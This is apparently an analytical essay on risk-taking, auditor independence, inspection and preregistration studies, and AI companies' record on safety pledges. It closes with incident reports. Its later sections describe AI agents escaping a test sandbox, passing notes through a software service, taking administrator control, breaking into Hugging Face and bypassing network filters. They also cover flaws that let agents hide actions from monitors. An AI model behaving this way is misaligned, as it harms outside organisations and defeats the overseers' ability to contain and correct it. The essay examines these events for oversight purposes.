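It can be reasonable to feel somewhat safer after a lucky escape. Suppose an engineer thinks a shortcut fails either 10% or 40% of the time and considers the two equally likely, so her overall estimate is 25%. If she tries it once and nothing goes wrong, her estimate should fall to 22%. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that their participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. A manager could therefore write the same risk on the form as last year and still approve something he would have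 refused then.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments that used stories about hurricanes and oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Suppose an AI agent tries to send confidential files to an outside server and fails only because a password expired that morning. "No data left the company" and "only an expired password stopped it" are both accurate reports, but someone who reads the second is more likely to fix the problem.

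These experiments add a comparison group, which Vaughan's account of NASA lacked. But the participants were responding to stories, with no crew at risk and no colleagues to argue with, so the results are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in a real launch meeting.

### Auditors whom the plants did not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory picks the auditor and pays for the work. Under the rules, the state regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which was less than it cost to take the measurements at most plants. This suggested that some auditors weren't taking them.

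Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The others kept the old system.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
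| Re-checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the colleges' |

Each change addresses a problem that the others would leave in place. If the plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor gains by being known as lenient, even if someone sometimes checks his work. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an auditor may make up the readings even when the plant can't dismiss him. And if nobody re-checks the readings, he can take a higher fee and still make them up.

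Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, to show the researchers how much false reporting there had been. For suspended particles, a kind of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. This difference can't be explained by plants aiming for that band to save money, or by the regulator setting the limit to suit them, because the colleges' readings would then have clustered there too.

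Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, most clearly for water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that fall, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

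The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the pollution limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. For plants less than one and a half times over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Only the dirtiest plants therefore had much to fear from honest reports.

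Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so nobody can say which of them produced the results. They found some hints that the accuracy bonus and the checks on auditors helped. Auditors at the reformed plants began to report noticeably more pollution just as the bonus started, while reports from the other plants showed no such jump. At plants under the old system, where auditors had not expected any checks, an audit firm's reports became more accurate soon after a surprise check on one of its clients. But the timing of the bonus was not random, and the researchers call the evidence on checks tentative. The trial also does not prove that random assignment of auditors would work on its own.

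The trial also lasted only two years. The researchers themselves point out that the colleges might in time have started colluding with the auditors.

### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

At about the same time, the same researchers tested whether Gujarat's regulator simply needed to inspect more often. The sample was 960 plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the project by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials. Half the plants got extra inspections, and so received more than twice as many visits as the other half. The extra visits went to plants at random rather than to those officials wanted to visit.

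Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the plants with extra inspections complied only slightly better. They suspect that most of the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Using a model of these choices, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model being right. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would have reduced pollution.

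Assigning auditors at random helped because plants could no longer choose their own, and a plant usually wants a lenient one. Choosing which plants to inspect at random seems to have wasted inspectors' time, because an honest inspector with a free choice would look for the worst plants. On the whole, Gujarat's inspectors used their discretion to pursue the plants they thought were dirtiest, though they may also have spared some friends in the industry, as Stigler would worry.

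Inspections had a clearer effect in California. The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often go where something has just gone wrong. A workplace with an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection, so a simple comparison can make inspections look more effective than they are. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment. But California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen.

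In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. With only a few hundred firms in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect, but the result counts against the claim that inspections ruin businesses.

Two differences may help explain why inspections achieved more in California than in Gujarat. First, many of the Gujarat plants that got no extra inspections still got ordinary ones, and a first inspection may do more good than a second. Second, the firms had different interests. A firm that prevents an injury saves on compensation, so an inspector may only have to point out the hazard, whereas a plant that treats its waste water pays for the treatment while most of the benefit goes to people downstream. Severe harm from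 AI is more like pollution than workplace injuries in this respect, because most of the victims would be outside the company.

Targeting may also matter for workplace safety. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, an analysis of federal inspections, estimates that the agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects by choosing those where a visit would help most. This estimate also comes from a simulation, so the agency would have to try the approach to find out whether it works.

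### Naming the measure of success in advance

A research group can have the same conflict of interest as a plant that picks its own auditor, because the people who hope for a result also choose how to measure it. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on each of twenty independent measures. Researchers who record all twenty and report whichever looks best have about a 40% chance of being able to announce a benefit, compared with 2.5% if they have to name one measure before the trial starts.

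Since about 2000, medical researchers have increasingly had to do this by entering their trials in a public register. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main measure. All 25 later trials had been registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) reported such a benefit.

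Twelve of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on another measure related to heart disease. If researchers had been free to choose the main measure after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so registration may not have caused the change. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones instead of placebos, because placebos were about equally common in both periods. They found it harder to rule out the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved so much that a new drug could add little. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running the trials. Because so much changed at once and there were so few trials, they say they cannot claim registration was the cause.

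Null results are also common in large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that only 33 (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main measure. By comparison, the earlier period's 57% looks suspiciously high and the later period's 8% looks rather low. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but we don't know how much.

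### What an AI evaluator could borrow

A frontier developer often decides which outsiders test its models, what they can see and whether to invite them back. This gives it power even over evaluators that charge nothing, because they can do little without access. The Gujarat trial gives a strong reason to let somebody else choose the evaluators. It also shows that rules about conduct may not be enough, because the old system already banned false reports and limited how long an auditor could serve one plant.

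Randomly assigning auditors would be harder to arrange for AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, but few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and those few need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in industries where it is costly to get to know a client, which seems sensible for AI too. Somebody would also have to pay the auditors, and the trial doesn't show whether an industry would accept a levy, because the researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central fund themselves.

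Re-checking might be easier for AI than for pollution. The colleges usually visited a plant about ten days after the auditor, and by then its emissions could have changed. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a different team could repeat tests on the same version months later. The team wouldn't have to repeat every test. If it repeated a random fifth, and an evaluator had invented ten results, it would have about an 89% chance of re-checking at least one of the ten. The team would need the model and the full records of the original tests.

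Developers could also register their tests by writing down, before they test a model, which tests they will run, which tools the model will have, how many attempts it will get and what result would count as dangerous. Medical researchers usually hope to find an effect, but a developer that wants to release a model hopes to find no danger. If it tries twenty set-ups and reports only the one in which the model showed the least dangerous ability, the model will look safer than it is. The registered plan should be a minimum, so testers who find something alarming should follow it up and report separately what they had planned and what they added.

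Dillon and Tinsley's work suggests an easy change to how companies review their own decisions. A reviewer could judge a decision, such as releasing a model or skipping a test, by what people knew at the time, before learning how it turned out. This should make reviewers less likely to excuse a bad decision because of good luck or fault a reasonable one because of bad luck.

### Without an agreed instrument

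The Gujarat reform depended on standard measurements and legal limits, which AI evaluators mostly lack. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, with the same technology and standard procedures. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre and the college found 300, one of the readings was very likely wrong.

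Suppose two teams test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. One finds little danger. The other has better prompts, more time and a biologist who knows where novices get stuck, and it finds a lot. Both teams may have been honest and careful. A second measurement can expose a fabricated result, but it can't always show which of two honest results is closer to the truth.

This makes it risky to copy the accuracy bonus. In Gujarat an auditor earned more by agreeing with the college, and the easiest way to agree was to measure properly. If AI evaluators were paid more for agreeing with each other, they might all run the same familiar tests, because that would be easiest, and so miss the same dangers. Rewarding them for finding dangers that others can confirm would be safer, although they might then neglect the dull work of showing that a safeguard holds.

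Some facts about AI development are much easier to check, such as how much computing power a training run used, how many attempts the model got at each task, or whether a safeguard was switched on during the test. Back-checks could make reporting of these facts more honest, even while people disagree about what the tests mean. In cybersecurity, a model either breaks into a test network or it doesn't, though the model may be capable of more than a failed attempt shows.

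Gujarat's auditors also announced their visits, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards. The colleges avoided this by visiting unannounced. Surprise visits won't help as much with an AI model that can recognise a test and behave better during it, because a repeat of the test may be just as recognisably artificial.

An honest evaluation of an AI model might also have as little effect as honest audits had on Gujarat's milder polluters, if the developer could release the model anyway without facing any consequences.

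There are also too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's. If an experimenter put six companies under each system and collected one report from each, even a fall in false reports from 29% to 5% would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance. Randomising tests rather than companies would be more practical. A developer could randomly assign half of a model's planned tests to its own staff and half to outsiders, then compare how often each group reported a danger. If the staff reported far fewer dangers, a third team could repeat some of the tests to find out whether the staff had been too lenient or the outsiders too alarmed.

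## How AI companies have kept their safety promises

There are too few frontier developers for a proper trial, but they have been making public safety promises since 2023. Quite a few of those promises have since conflicted with a deadline, competition from a rival or an unfavourable test result. Studies that count kept promises cover many companies, but they mostly count promises that were easy to keep, so the harder ones have to be examined one at a time.

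### Counting promises and responses

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had signed up by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, publishing reports on significant new models, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into detailed items and scores the 16 companies on whether public evidence shows they met each one. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54%.

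A zero means that a company had published nothing that earned it a point. The company might still guard its model weights well and have good reason not to publish the details. The study therefore measures how much outsiders can verify, and its main recommendation is that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can check. OpenAI scored high although it is involved in most of the disputes below. This is less surprising than it looks, because publishing more can raise a company's score and also gives its critics more material.

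Promises with a deadline are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR could find only twelve companies with a framework. xAI met the February deadline with a draft and promised a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises, pointed out that xAI had missed this second deadline. xAI published the revised version in August.

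Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report some weeks later, so anyone who used the model in those weeks did so without the report. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said the first release had been experimental, and whether it broke a promise depends on whether an experimental release counts as a release.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a newer Belfer Center study published in November 2026, examines how companies respond when outsiders find problems. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, 211 of which described a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. The researchers classed 179 of these as significant risks,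 using criteria set in advance. They found no specific and proportionate response by the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a fault would therefore count as having done nothing. If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154 significant findings counted as having no response, 43% of all significant findings would still have had none, and outsiders can't tell whether half is a reasonable guess. Governments did not do much better. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings and had taken binding action only once.

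Companies sometimes respond publicly to outside testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent. The testers combined these with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says such testing has improved its security, but the company chose which examples to publish.

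A fix can also be public without anyone having checked it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in the summer of 2026. One flaw they found could let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

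### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. ChatGPT was growing quickly, and OpenAI's products needed the same chips.

Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Citing unnamed sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%.

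A couple of months later, Sam Altman reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. But he now promised at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures in general. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the original promise would have been for 20 units, or 5 a year for four years. If the company later used 400 units a year, the new promise would be for at least 80 a year, sixteen times as much. However, this computing power would no longer be reserved for a team working on superhuman AI, and OpenAI could count anything it regarded as safety work towards the 20%, perhaps including its chatbot's filters.

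If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI broke the original promise during the team's short existence. The company could have argued that it still had three years to catch up, but disbanding the team made that argument hard to defend.

### The board that could fire the chief executive

OpenAI also made a promise about its structure. A non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. In June 2023 Altman cited this as a reason to trust the company, telling an interviewer, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

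OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

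Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is an imperfect test of a safety promise because accounts differ on the role safety played in it. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

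The reasons are disputed, but in 2023 OpenAI's board correctly used its legal power to remove the chief executive, and the decision still didn't last a week. A board that ordered the company to stop training a model would depend on staff and investors just as the 2023 board did. They might be more willing to accept the order if the board explained its reasons, which the 2023 board hardly did.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

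In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In October 2024, Anthropic added in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

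The policy was first seriously tested in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards that the policy required. About a week before the release, it had narrowed the security part of those safeguards so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anyone who checked the release only against the policy then in force would have concluded that Anthropic had kept its promise, without seeing that the company had recently weakened it.

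Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a company with a large lead can take more care without losing the race, so a pledge that applies only to such a company applies mainly when it is easy to keep. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. It replaced the old pledge with regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

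Anthropic changed its pledge openly, but it did so before the situation it feared had arisen, so nobody found out whether it would have kept the original pledge when doing so harmed its own interests.

### Two readings of one rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic released a rival model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cyberattack capability under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definite evidence that the model had reached this level and said it was treating it as "High" as a precaution.

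The framework also called for safeguards against models rated High, in case they deceived their overseers or sabotaged their work. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. This accusation was more serious than earlier ones of its kind because California's new law had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the extra safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal through a long task without supervision. Its indirect tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The Midas Project thought these tests were too weak to establish that the model lacked this autonomy, and other critics said the original wording was perfectly clear.

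OpenAI seems to have applied different standards of evidence to the two halves of its rule. It treated the cyber capability as present because it couldn't rule it out, but treated the autonomy as absent because its tests hadn't found any. Applying the first standard to both would have triggered the safeguards. There may be good reasons for the difference, since long-range autonomy is hard to test and a rule that assumed every model had it would catch many harmless ones. But unless California's attorney general takes a company to court, the company decides what its own rules mean. OpenAI explained its reading only as it released the model, when it could have clarified the text earlier, with less at stake.

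### "Employee-like access"

Altman made a more specific promise on 12 September 2026, that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and the Hugging Face break-in had drawn public attention to what models do before release.

Several groups quickly spelled out what such access should involve. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* took it to mean access to a developer's systems, staff and documentation, and recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every three months. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, said that evaluators must keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and have no other significant business with the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary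 for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published its own principles, one of which would give companies time to fix problems before assessors made them public.

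On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most outside evaluators had previously been given much less access. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the assessors' own announcements show that the four agreements differ a good deal. Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

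| Assessor | Task | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Sets its own priorities, but within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
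| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to debug training and improve alignment | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

The agreements restrict the scope of the work more than the term "employee-like" suggests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

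Apollo's contact with OpenAI's staff is also limited. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These limits matter because, under structural secrecy, an engineer who knows that a monitor keeps crashing may not be among the employees selected for Apollo to speak to, and may not realise that the assessors would want to hear about it.

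Suppose the engineer is on the list and tells Apollo that the monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from published gossip while still giving readers useful information.

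OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, but Apollo's agreement doesn't allow OpenAI to have a finding redacted just because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly if redactions affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer's exercise, when METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary. CNA reports that they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

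More importantly, Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, though it will examine at least one. An unreleased model prompted the pledge by breaking into Hugging Face, so Transluce couldn't tell the public what it found about that kind of model. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, and Transluce can also complain to the committee about its access.

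The assessors also differ in their independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

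A dispute over the assessment's scope broke out within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced work covering training, evaluations and the use of models inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

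Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he replied that assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man named a request that OpenAI had refused. Their accounts may agree on the facts, since one very large run is only part of one model's training.

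In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI responded to the wider criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI has a legitimate worry that evaluators could take its secrets to a rival, but it presumably had the same worry when it made the pledge.

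So far OpenAI hasn't kept the pledge as most people would understand it. It has called the agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. That assessment will be a fair test of whether OpenAI is working toward employee-like access or has settled for less.

### When the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped work when stopping was expensive. In early August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, although it did not yet know whether Astra had reached the Critical level, at which its framework required a halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

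OpenAI stopped before its rule strictly required it to. Its decision to start again was less reassuring for outsiders, because OpenAI both set the standard for adequate safeguards and judged that it had met that standard.

The next halt was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The halt in the framework depended on what a model could do, whereas this one followed a failure to contain a model.

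Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and ITPro both say this was because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. This is probably the best evidence that a test result alone can stop a product at OpenAI, since the model had not caused a public scandal of its own and customers were waiting for it.

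IT Brief New Zealand describes a less public case. During a limited internal trial, an OpenAI model used for long, open-ended work kept probing its surroundings after it ran into restrictions, whereas earlier systems had tended to stop. OpenAI cut off access, turned the incidents into new tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and brought the model back on a restricted basis. In Tinsley and Dillon's terms, its staff treated a near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

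Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Later in the year, Anthropic delayed a training run and paused general releases. It had dropped its pledge to pause before it took any of these steps.

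These cases suggest that AI companies can stop despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop alone or for long. Most of the stops lasted weeks, and in August the two companies' pauses overlapped, so each could see that a main rival had slowed down too. Most stops also followed an incident, when carrying on as usual would have been embarrassing. Anthropic's delay of its next training run seems to be an exception. A company might behave differently if an obscure test produced a worrying result and there had been no recent incident.

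A company's promise to stop also lets rivals and governments plan ahead, which they can't do if stopping depends on a chief executive's good judgement, even when that judgement turns out to be better than a fixed rule.

### Which promises were broken

Most of these cases don't fall neatly into one category, usually because a single fact is missing from the public record.

| Promise | Outcome so far | What would settle it |
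|---|---|---|
| xAI's date for a revised framework | Broken | The published dates already do |
| 20% of computing power for Superalignment | Probably broken | OpenAI's records of what the team requested and received |
| OpenAI's board can remove the chief executive | Followed without protecting | The evidence the directors had when they voted |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Rewritten | Whether a later model would have triggered the old rule |
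| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Broken, or followed on a lenient reading | What staff took the rule to mean before the launch |
| Employee-like access at OpenAI | Not kept so far | The requests OpenAI refuses, and the terms in 2027 |
| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | Kept, and started early | Logs of which runs stopped, and the case for restarting |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld at the company's discretion | Whether OpenAI still uses the model internally |

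The last row matters because withholding a model does little to reduce the risks of using it inside the company. If OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra every day, the public would be safer from misuse by customers, but not from the behaviour that made OpenAI withhold it.

The cases above are also a skewed sample. Outsiders hear about a broken promise when somebody resigns, leaks information or compares two versions of a document, and about a kept one when the company announces it. If a safety team privately asked for a launch to be postponed by a week, the sample would leave that out whether or not the company agreed. So nobody can work out from these cases how often companies keep their promises.

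Some of the missing facts would be easy to publish. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If all four assessors did the same, readers could check the argument between Meinke and Chen against a list of requests and responses.

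## What AI incident reports and insiders reveal

Incident reports and insiders can show what a company's staff knew before the public did. The fullest account so far is the 37-page technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Most of it is about software, but it includes a timeline of the warnings staff received and how they responded.

### Eight weeks of warnings

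In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the models as agents, programs that work through a long task by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in a service OpenAI provided for installing software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

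Similar behaviour had started in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent that could not reach the files it needed for its task tried to get online and failed. Within a week, agents were using the software service as a message board to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and also noticed some disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whether the team told anyone.

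If the news never left that team, this was structural secrecy. But the team may also have had no particular reason to pass it on. OpenAI describes its models' search for unintended shortcuts as a constant problem, and staff who see odd behaviour that often can't report all of it. OpenAI also allowed some training runs limited internet access, so staff could easily have assumed that a stray connection came from a wrong setting.

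Whatever the reason, the delay did more harm than it would have done with an ordinary machine, because models can get better at exploiting a fault as they are trained. OpenAI went on training models while the message board and the route to the internet were open. When it later reviewed a training run behind the model that led the attack, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during the run.

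On 27 June a security tool flagged probing inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw agents using the software service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but responders do not seem to have discovered this until July.

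The advice fits two common patterns of organisational failure. Staff may have got used to agents misbehaving, and they seem to have needed a reason to stop rather than a reason to carry on, as NASA's managers did before the *Challenger* launch. A more innocent explanation is that an alarm about hacking is easy to discount during a hacking test, and that there was no sign yet that anyone outside OpenAI was affected. But this explanation is incomplete, because the test asked agents to break into particular target programs, and the responders had worked out that the agents were misusing OpenAI's own service instead.

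Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the service and it went down. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken it over, and they took it offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service without the known weaknesses and told the company that makes the software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to reach the internet again.

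The repair was quick and competent. In Tinsley and Dillon's terms, though, OpenAI treated the takeover as a disaster that had not happened. The responders closed the holes they knew about, as security teams normally do, but the agents were still looking for new ones. Production pressure may explain why OpenAI restarted so soon, but OpenAI gives no reason for the date, and nobody has published a message or schedule that shows why.

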